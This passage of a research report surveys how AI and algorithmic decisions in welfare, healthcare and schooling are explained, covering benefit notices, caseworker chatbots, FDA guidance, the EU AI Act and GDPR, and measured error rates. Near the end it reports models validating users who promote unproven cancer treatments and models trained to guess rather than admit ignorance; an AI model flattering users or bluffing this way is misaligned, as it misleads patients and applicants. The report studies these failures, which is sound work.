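| Unemployment benefit ($900 every two weeks) | $1,950.30 |
| Total | $2,678.41 |
| Ordinary limit for one person | $1,354 |
| Higher limit that applies to some households | $2,082 |

These figures gave the man something to dispute. He testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefit wouldn't count, and without it his income would have been far below both limits. The regulations do count it, so he lost. Nobody could work out from the one-sentence reason that, if he had also lost his job, his income would have been $1,950.30 and the outcome would have depended on which limit applied.

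No language model was involved, but suppose one had recommended stopping the payments and the county had sent the man a perfectly faithful feature attribution. He might have learned that "unemployment" affected the output more than "wages" did. He still wouldn't have known what income the county had recorded or whether the law counts unemployment benefit, and his appeal would depend on both. An inspector, however, would want to know whether the model had responded to the man's address instead.

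### Factors without facts

The Swedish Public Employment Service has sent letters with much the same weakness. Since 2020 it has used a neural network, not a language model, to help decide which jobseekers get a place on a support programme. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses how the agency explains these decisions.

The network uses 26 kinds of information to estimate a person's chance of finding work within six months. The agency combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed, and classes them as too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far from the job market. A template then produces the letter. One letter lists length of unemployment, unemployment history, city and working time as the main factors, but doesn't include how long the person had been unemployed or whether living in that city helped or hurt.

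The list of factors in the letter can also mislead. Length of unemployment always comes first. The other factors come from a simple model that imitates the network, and they explain the estimated chance of finding work, not the final decision. If a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks is judged too near to the job market, age may have lowered the estimated chance, but the letter would still list it as a reason for that judgement. The letters also leave out the thresholds between the three groups, which the agency adjusts partly to control how many people enrol, so a jobseeker could miss out because a threshold moved and never know it.

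A letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gives a better explanation. People can receive half compensation for disability only if their ability to work has fallen by at least half. The recipient had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, so the agency concluded that their ability had improved and cut the compensation to a quarter. The recipient can object that the hours are wrong, or that working them doesn't show an improvement.

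A language model could easily write every refusal in this form. But it could state the wrong income or cite a rule that doesn't apply just as fluently, so somebody would still have to check each letter against the file and the law.

### Checking an explanation against the law

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried to automate part of that check. Their system tests whether the reason in a notice legally supports the decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it. In the San Diego case, it worked like this:

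1. **Turn the law into rules.** The researchers built a fixed vocabulary from the CalFresh regulations, with terms such as "gross income" and "household size". OpenAI's o1 model then translated each provision into a logical rule and stored it with its citation. The income rule is: if GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), then the applicant is not eligible.
2. **Translate the explanation.** The model put the county's reason into the same vocabulary. Here the result was identical to the legal rule.
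3. **Add the facts and the decision.** The system entered a household of one, an income of $2,678.41, a limit of $2,082 and the decision to stop payments.
4. **Look for a contradiction.** A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, found no conflict. The explanation passed.
5. **Name the provision.** If the statements had conflicted, the solver would have picked out a small group responsible for the conflict and given the citations.

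A pass means that the stated reason is consistent with the law and the decision, but the facts could still be wrong. An explanation can also fail when the decision was correct.

The researchers tested the system on 50 appeal cases, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They made a faulty version of each by reversing the decision, so that the San Diego notice, for example, gave excessive income as the reason for an approval. The system classified about 98% of the 100 original and reversed cases correctly. It was worse at naming the provisions involved, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 means naming all the right provisions and no others.

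These contradictions were much cruder than mistakes in real notices are likely to be. Most readers would notice without software that "your income is too high" can't justify an approval. The researchers conclude that their method finds violations even when an explanation looks reasonable to human readers, but they made the violations themselves and didn't test the explanations with any readers.

A county is more likely to count income that the law exempts, or to overlook an exception. The San Diego case shows how such an error could go undetected. The researchers entered the higher limit of $2,082, while the county's calculation used $1,354. The check gave the right answer because the man's income exceeded both limits, but for someone with $1,950 a month, the choice of limit could have changed the answer.

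Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law also contains discretionary judgements that can't be fully written as rules. An office could still run a check like this before sending a letter, and it would work even if nobody could explain the model behind the decision. The obvious next step is to test it on real notices that judges have overturned.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

Many people get help with their applications from caseworkers at non-profit organisations, who don't decide the claims but need to know the rules. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 such caseworkers in Los Angeles and gave each a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. One was whether an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were deliberately hard and based on common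 errors in SNAP cases, and experts had checked the answers.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They scripted the suggestions to control how many were right.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
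| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

On average, caseworkers with suggestions answered 70.4% of questions correctly, 21 percentage points more than those without. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary by Chen, Esposito and colleagues for the chatbot's developer, Nava, puts the improvement at 40%. This is probably a relative gain, since 21 points is about 43% of the 49% that caseworkers without suggestions scored. The improvement is also an average across scripted chatbots, and more than half of the caseworkers who had one saw suggestions that were nearly always right. Nava's real chatbot correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% of a sample of questions that it had to answer in its own words.

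Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The researchers compared answers to 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

| Caseworkers' accuracy | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium questions | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard questions | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the first row is a rough estimate, but it suggests that caseworkers often gave up answers they would have got right alone. They also ignored a lot of good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right.

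The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was, with a correlation of 0.04 between perceived and real accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it didn't change significantly with its quality.

An explanation might have helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones, but the researchers didn't vary the explanations. They propose adding exact quotations from the policy and are studying whether these improve accuracy. They also warn that quotations help only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to read them. About 37% of their participants failed a demanding attention check. The dermatology experiment with CORA is another reason for caution, because physicians often abandoned right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

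According to *Assistive Chatbot*, Nava PBC's page about its chatbot for caseworkers, the tool shows direct quotations from its sources so that caseworkers can verify an answer while on the phone with a client. Sixty-one caseworkers from six organisations had access to it in a 14-week pilot. About 65% used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. Forty per cent of survey respondents were keen to recommend it. The answers were easier to read than the policy manuals but still required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th.

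The pilot compared caseworkers with and without the chatbot, so it can't show what the quotations contributed. A trial that gave all caseworkers the same suggestions, but showed the quotations to only half of them, would test their effect.

### Finding the facts

An office has to establish the facts before it can state them correctly in a letter. In unemployment insurance, an official called an adjudicator often has to find out why somebody left a job, and the worker and the employer may disagree. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with adjudicators in Colorado to design a tool for this fact-finding. It suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift, and then drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit.

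Eight adjudicators tried the tool on old claims from people who had quit their jobs, using it in some weeks and not in others. All eight rated it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of only four seconds per case, a difference that could easily be chance. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had been written with the tool showed no clear preference for those drafts.

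The tool would have looked much better if it had been compared only with past practice. In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the office had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. However, they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

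The trial did not vary explanations either, but it is a hopeful example of people checking a model's work. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. An experienced adjudicator can probably judge a question by reading it, without knowing why the model wrote it. A recommendation to refuse a claim would be harder to judge because the adjudicator would have to look for evidence on both sides.

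Child welfare depends even more on judgement. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language models to search caseworkers' notes for progress towards the goals in each family's plan. One plan called for a parent to learn to control his anger, so that the children would grow up with parents who could handle conflict.

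The models could help flag progress or departures from a plan. They failed to detect developments that took social work training to recognise, which is where staff most wanted help. A model can presumably find a note that a father attended an anger management course much more easily than it can tell whether his children are now safe at home. If an agency kept a family under supervision because a model had marked a goal as unmet, the family would need to see the notes behind that judgement and be able to correct them. Moon and colleagues studied what the models could find in the notes, but did not study how to explain it to families.

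### What applicants think

People who have been refused benefits often don't know what went wrong. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been refused SNAP benefits at least once. Vague letters had led applicants to reapply without knowing what to fix. One person didn't know whether a caseworker would treat money borrowed from a relative as a loan or as income. One interviewee accused a caseworker of recording tens of thousands of dollars in earnings that didn't exist. An applicant can spot such a mistake only if the office discloses the figure.

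The interviewees also tried a chatbot based on GPT-4o and a state policy manual. One found its explanation much more thorough than the two sentences in a sample refusal letter. Another wanted it to "tell where in the regulations it is". Half of the interviewees accepted its answers without wanting to check them.

That is risky because a chatbot with only the manual and the letter can explain the rule but has no access to what the caseworker recorded. If it gives a missing payslip as the reason when the real problem was a wrong income figure, the applicant will fix the wrong thing.

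Benefit recipients are also more wary of automated decisions than other people are. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and UK. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision (eight weeks, for example) and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly refused more people. The extra risk ranged from 5% to 30%. Many people accepted small losses in accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

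In the UK survey, telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Perhaps respondents realised that an appeal takes time and may not succeed. The man in San Diego kept his food benefit while he waited for his hearing, but he knew he might have to pay it back if he lost.

### Does a fairer-sounding reason help anyone appeal?

Giving people reasons makes decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three hypothetical decisions, about moving a refugee to another city, a daycare place and a university place. Participants read that either a human or a fully automated process had made the decisions. The researchers also varied the reasons given, and participants rated fairness from 1 to 7.

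| Reason given | Increase in fairness over no reason: human decision | Increase in fairness over no reason: automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and why this person was refused | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the decision | 0.74 | 1.10 |

People rated human decisions about half a point fairer than automated ones, or slightly more, when no individual reasons were given. Giving individual reasons shrank the gap to about 0.2 points, mainly by making automated decisions seem fairer.

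The first row of the table shows a problem with using fairness ratings to choose explanations. A statement that the office followed the applicable regulations made refusals seem fairer, even though it contains no useful information. An office could raise its ratings this way without giving anyone a better chance of correcting a mistake.

Even the individual reasons in this experiment would be of limited use in an appeal. In the daycare case, one letter said that the centres the mother had chosen had no places left, but she couldn't tell from this whether a place had gone to a family with a weaker claim. Another said she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. This might help with her next application, but it gave her no grounds to challenge the refusal.

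Reasons that make a refusal seem fair could discourage people from contesting one that is wrong. That would matter a lot in SNAP, where Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44% of denials are incorrect. Researchers could test whether an explanation helps by giving people refusal letters, some with a wrong fact or a misapplied rule, along with the applicants' documents. They could then count how often people appeal the wrong refusals and accept the right ones, and check whether they identify the mistake. None of the studies of applicants described here measured this.

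### Advice on policy

When an official uses a model to prepare advice, there may be no individual applicant to notice a mistake. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the country's employment department a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

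Someone could have caught the invented works by looking up every reference before publication. Checking each claim against its source would catch more errors, but it wouldn't reveal what a summary leaves out. Suppose 2,000 people reply to a consultation on bus services, and 40 of them explain that a new type of stop is unusable in a wheelchair. A summary could omit this problem and still be accurate in every sentence. To notice the omission, an analyst would need a count of the replies the model had put under each theme, a way to open those replies, and a list of the replies that fitted no theme.

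Omissions were also the main weakness when researchers asked models about benefit rules. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments, begun in 2024, on using models to turn SNAP and Medicaid policies into software. When the researchers asked who was eligible for a programme in a particular state, the answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but only 2.0 for completeness. The experiments used early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and current models would probably do much better. But an official who relied on such an answer to draft a rule might not notice a missing exception, because nothing in the text would look wrong.

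Showing how a system found its information can help people use government data. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026), in *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, first showed eight German city officials an assistant that answers questions from public datasets. It displayed its steps, the database query it ran and the data it retrieved. The officials considered explanations crucial for verifying the answers. A query is more dependable than a rationale for this purpose because it records what the system did and an analyst can run it again.

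The researchers then tested a revised version with 223 Texans and official Texas data. Written reasoning steps helped people interpret the data and find information. Adding a catalogue of the available datasets made people understand the data less well, perhaps because it overwhelmed them. The design also increased trust in government, which is good only if the answers are right.

Analysts may need the catalogue, even though the Texans did better without it. If an assistant answers a question about school spending from one dataset, a member of the public may only want to know how it got the figure. An analyst also has to consider whether another dataset would have given a different figure, but the reasoning steps cover only the data the assistant used.

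## What does the law require to be explained, and to whom?

Doctors who use a language model, people affected by its output and regulators who supervise it have different legal rights to an explanation. Most of these rights cover the tool in general or the reasons for a decision, and very few cover how the model arrived at a particular output.

### The independent-review test in US healthcare

US law doesn't directly require software that advises doctors to come with an explanation, but it gives developers a reason to provide one. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it last reissued on 29 January 2026. The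 guidance isn't binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to regulate.

Software is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
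- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

For software to pass the independent-review test in the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use it, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it and what data they used. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing. The agency also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. It recommends putting the most important information first so that the rest doesn't overwhelm them.

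Two of the FDA's examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program identifies the full study reports, picks out the studies that best match the patient and includes the drugs' warnings, so the FDA doesn't consider it a device. The depression program is a device because it does none of this. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is also a device, partly because doctors can't find out which variables influenced its recommendations.

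Software for urgent decisions also falls outside the exemption. A clinician who receives a sepsis alert is unlikely to have time to review its basis, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Software that advises patients or their carers is not exempt either, however good its explanations are.

### How a language model could pass or fail

There is no separate test for language models. At FDA's town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), an official said that software built on a language model may pass if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

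The advice against ibuprofen could qualify, since the FDA's examples of potentially exempt software include warnings that a drug is unsuitable for a patient with a particular condition. The system could show the kidney result and ramipril prescription from the patient's record, and flag that the kidney test is a year old. It could also quote the current guideline and show how the patient meets its criteria. The January 2026 guidance makes it easier to recommend a single option, because the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

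The same model would probably not qualify for the exemption if it showed the doctor only its advice and a fluent rationale without sources. It would certainly not qualify if the developer offered it to the patient instead of the doctor, or if it also analyzed the patient's scans.

Describing the data could be the hardest part. The FDA wants doctors to be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may not know what that model learned from. The company could describe the guidelines its system searches and the results of its own tests, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

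The test concerns what the software is meant to enable, so a product could pass without any evidence that doctors catch its mistakes. The FDA may ask for usability testing in doubtful cases but doesn't recommend a particular kind. This is a weakness because physicians who saw the passages behind CORA's answers still often switched from right answers to wrong ones.

A language model that fails the test may need FDA review as a device. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper doesn't change policy. It also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA raises the possibility that companies such as OpenAI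 or Anthropic could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could then refer to with permission. That would help the regulator, but doctors might never see the file.

### Labels for predictive tools in health records

US rules on health-record software have required a more general kind of explanation, but they are about to become weaker. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, the data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

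The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule in October 2026 that removes both requirements. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The labels are therefore still formally required in early December.

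ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That may be fair for doctors at the bedside, who have little time to read 31 facts about a sepsis alert and can't tell from them whether a particular alert is right. The labels are more useful to people who decide whether a hospital should buy the tool, or who investigate it after something goes wrong. Developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to publish much of the same information, but a sepsis alert can't qualify for that exemption.

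### Schools and public offices under the EU's AI Act

The main duties to explain in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses. In education, they include deciding who gets a place, assessing what level of education a person should receive, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. In public services, they include deciding whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, and granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming them.

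A model that marks final exams or recommends stopping a benefit would therefore usually be high-risk. A chatbot that only explains how to expand a bracket probably wouldn't be, but one that assesses students and uses the results to steer their lessons could be. Summarising replies to a consultation isn't on the list. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision, unless they profile people.

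Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for staff to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions to the school or office must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but this wording doesn't require every system to have such features.

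Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the teachers who reviewed Geniebook's AI marks often left wrong ones unchanged.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the school or office that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation. The right applies if the decision was based on a high-risk system's output, it has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

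Suppose a student fails a final mathematics exam that a model helped to mark. The school might explain that the model proposed 1 mark out of 3 for one question, that a teacher checked and confirmed it, and that the student lost marks for expanding the bracket wrongly. The student would then know what to dispute. The school wouldn't have to teach the algebra or describe how the model processes equations.

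Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage of patients but not ordinary advice to a doctor about a diagnosis or a drug. The woman with knee pain couldn't use this article to find out why her doctor's system had advised against ibuprofen.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems. Some older systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act has a grace period for products already on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new law clarifies this grace period.

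It is less clear whether the delay also covers Article 86, which is in a later chapter than the high-risk rules, in a section on remedies. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the framework for those systems doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably have a weak case.

### Automated decisions and the Court's 2025 ruling

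An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some people a right to an explanation. Under Article 15, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right clearly applies when a decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result.

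The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency couldn't avoid the duty by arguing that the process was too complicated. If it believed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

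The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, matters for language models because an office can produce one without understanding the neural network. For example, if a model refused a benefit application with no human involvement, the office could rerun the case several times with a lower recorded income to see whether the decision changed.

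The right is much less certain when a person makes the final decision, but an office can't avoid it by having someone approve every output without looking. That person must have real influence on the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 should partly fill the gap between these cases and genuinely human decisions, because it covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system.

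### Can generated text give the reasons for a decision?

Public authorities had to give reasons long before they used computers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an official who ends someone's welfare payments should state the reasons and indicate the evidence. Federal rules for SNAP require a notice that gives the reason in easily understood language. German law requires written decisions to give the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to its decision, and EU institutions have a similar duty. Reasons let people decide whether to appeal and let courts review the decision. Having to write them can also make officials think more carefully.

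*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) argues that a language model can't do this job. Its example is an imagined office that scores disability claims by the words in them, with 100 points needed to qualify. A claimant might lose 50 points for being able to walk, but only 25 if they need a walker and can walk only 300 feet. An official could explain that rule. A system trained on past cases might deduct 20 points from some of these claimants and 30 from others, then add exceptions to the exceptions until nobody could explain the score.

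The office might then ask a language model to write the reasons, using past decisions as examples. The result could look exactly like a proper decision. Pasquale and Malgieri object that the reasons would still be written to fit the outcome, while the real grounds would be somewhere in the score. Correcting invented facts and removing bias wouldn't solve this problem.

Their description of language models as next-word predictors that can't apply law to facts is dated, because models have become much better at reasoning since 2024. But their main objection doesn't depend on how capable the model is, because even an excellent lawyer who saw only the file and the final score couldn't report the grounds for that score.

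In one year, 36% of about a million applicants for US disability benefits succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited too long. Pasquale and Malgieri would let a score speed up payments to people with urgent and obvious claims, without written reasons, but would never let automation refuse a plausible claim.

An official can adopt a model's draft and take responsibility for it, as officials already do with letters written by junior colleagues. Suppose a model drafts a letter refusing an application because a payslip is missing. The official checks the file, confirms that the payslip is missing and that the rules require one, and signs the letter. The missing payslip is now the official's reason for the refusal. The applicant can dispute that reason, and a court can review it, without knowing why the model produced the draft.

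This reply is convincing if the official really makes the decision. It doesn't help when nobody reads the draft or someone signs it after a glance, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the official read it carefully. Pasquale and Malgieri also point out that writing an opinion can lead judges to change their minds. An official who receives a finished draft has less opportunity to do so. A sensible precaution would be for the official to record the decisive facts and a provisional decision before opening the draft.

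Adopting the draft also can't remove a bias in how the model selects cases. Suppose the model recommends refusal for people with missing payslips in one district but overlooks missing payslips elsewhere. Every refusal letter could be correct, and officials could honestly endorse each one, even though the office treated that district unfairly. An inspector would have to compare many cases to find the pattern. The AI Act will help because it requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for regulators and to design the systems to record events automatically.

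Pasquale and Malgieri warn that the Act's high-risk rules would cover the scoring system but not a separate model that writes the reasons. The gap may be smaller when one model both produces the score and writes the reasons, since that model would be evaluating eligibility itself.

### Does any of these laws require a faithful explanation?

| Setting | Recipient | Content of the explanation | Legal source | Status in early December 2026 |
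|---|---|---|---|---|
| US healthcare | Clinician | Inputs, sources, testing and gaps in the patient's data | Cures Act and FDA guidance | In force, as a condition of exemption |
| US healthcare | Users of certified record software | 31 facts about a predictive tool | ONC certification rules | About to end |
| EU education and public services | School or office, and staff who oversee the system | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
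| EU education and public services | Student or applicant | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Probably usable from 2 December 2027 |
| EU education and public services | Regulator | Technical documentation and logs | AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Automated decisions in any EU setting | Person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | GDPR, Article 15, and case C-203/22 | In force |
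| Public administration | Person affected and reviewing court | Facts, rules and reasons behind the decision | Duty to give reasons | In force |

None of these laws requires an account of the computations inside a language model. The GDPR comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". An office that forwarded only the model's own rationale couldn't know whether it had met that standard, so it would need tests such as rerunning the case with different data. In the FDA's mammogram example, doctors should likewise be able to learn which variables influenced a recommendation, but a developer can choose to have its product regulated as a device instead.

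Article 86 requires a true account of the system's role in the decision, which an office can give without knowing how the model works. The duty to give reasons concerns the authority's own grounds for the decision, so an official who signs a plausible letter without considering the case breaches it, even if the letter describes the model's behaviour perfectly.

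## How accurate must the facts be in each setting, and how should doubt be shown?

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but a figure such as 98% means little unless users know what happens in the other 2% of cases. A model that is wrong 2% of the time could be adequate for algebra practice but too unreliable for drug doses.

Errors do more harm in some settings than in others. A wrong hint about 3(x − 4) wastes a few minutes of a student's time, while too much paracetamol can cause fatal liver damage. It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A county can repay a food benefit that it wrongly stopped, but the family will already have gone short of food.

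Some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A student given the wrong answer x = 9 can put it back into the equation and see that the two sides don't match. But a patient told to take too much paracetamol may feel well for the first day, and an applicant wrongly told that their income is too high may believe it and never appeal.

Mistakes also differ in how many people they affect. A wrong answer about one patient's dose usually harms only that patient, but if a benefits chatbot uses last year's income limit, every caseworker who asks about the limit gets the same wrong answer. The chatbot could still be right 98% of the time, with nearly all its mistakes affecting households close to the limit.

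### When should a model decline to answer?

A model should answer only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer and c the cost of a wrong one. If declining to answer counts as zero, answering is worthwhile when

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0

which is the same as

p > c / (b + c)

The values in these examples are invented. When the model declines, the doctor looks up the dose, the student tries the exercise again, or the applicant waits to speak to a caseworker. A right answer saves that effort, so b is always 1.

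| Answer | b | c | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug dose | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| A hint for a practice exercise | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| "You qualify for this benefit" | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| "You don't qualify for this benefit" | 1 | 19 | 95% |

If the chance that an applicant qualifies for benefits is between 5% and 75%, the chatbot should refer them to a caseworker instead of answering yes or no. A "no" requires more certainty than a "yes" because somebody who wrongly believes they don't qualify may go without food, while a wasted application is a nuisance.

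Declining to answer can also do harm. If no one else can supply the dose and the delay causes a harm of 10, the threshold for answering falls to (99 − 10) / (1 + 99), or 89%.

Many tests of language models in effect set c to zero. Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* describes OpenAI's argument that most models are trained and tested as if they were sitting an exam where guessing is better than admitting ignorance. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so a model scores best by always guessing.

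The rule also depends on calibration. If a model reports a 99.5% chance of being right about doses but is right only 95% of the time, it will answer and lose an average of 4 points per answer (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99).

### Measured error rates

Few published results come close to 99% accuracy, and researchers count errors in different ways. For summaries of consultations, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences. The rate was 1.47% for invented material and 3.45% for omissions. They classed 44% of the inventions as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A fifth of the inventions were in the plan, the part of the note that determines what happens to the patient next.

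Even if only 1.47% of sentences contain something invented, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries will contain at least one such sentence, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.9853²⁰ = 26%).

Other medical tasks have produced higher rates of invented information. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a tool built into hospital records that doctors found easy to use, but that regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the records. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a system invented information for 19.7% of the 213 prescriptions it checked, most often a problem with the dose. Giving it information from the drugs' package inserts cut this to 4.7%, which would still be too many errors for the hypothetical 99% threshold.

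Factual accuracy can vary greatly between models. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* compared 24 answers from each of five models. GPT-5.4 Thinking made no factual errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each made errors in one answer, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in five and DeepSeek-V3.2 in nine. None of the errors posed more than a low risk to patients. However, a model that makes no errors in 24 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 12%.

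In education, the Geniebook marking system that Uma and colleagues tested in 2026 was wrong on 16% of four-mark mathematics questions. In public services, results published in 2026 showed that Nava's chatbot for caseworkers was wrong on 15% of multiple-choice questions about food benefits and 24% of a sample of questions that it had to answer in its own words. Under the invented values above, an accuracy of 76% would barely justify telling people that they qualify and wouldn't justify telling them that they don't. But average accuracy isn't enough to decide what to do with a particular answer, because a chatbot that is right 76% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time about household size and 50% about students.

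Error rates also depend on how people ask. For *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,272 conversations between simulated users and 14 models available in 2025. The share of unsafe conversations was 5.1% when the user's beliefs fitted the evidence and 14.4% when the user promoted unproven treatments or doubted proven ones. Most of the critical failures came from a request to write promotional material for a treatment, which few patients would make. Still, most tests use neutral questions, and a patient may instead ask, "So I should get this, that's safe, right?"

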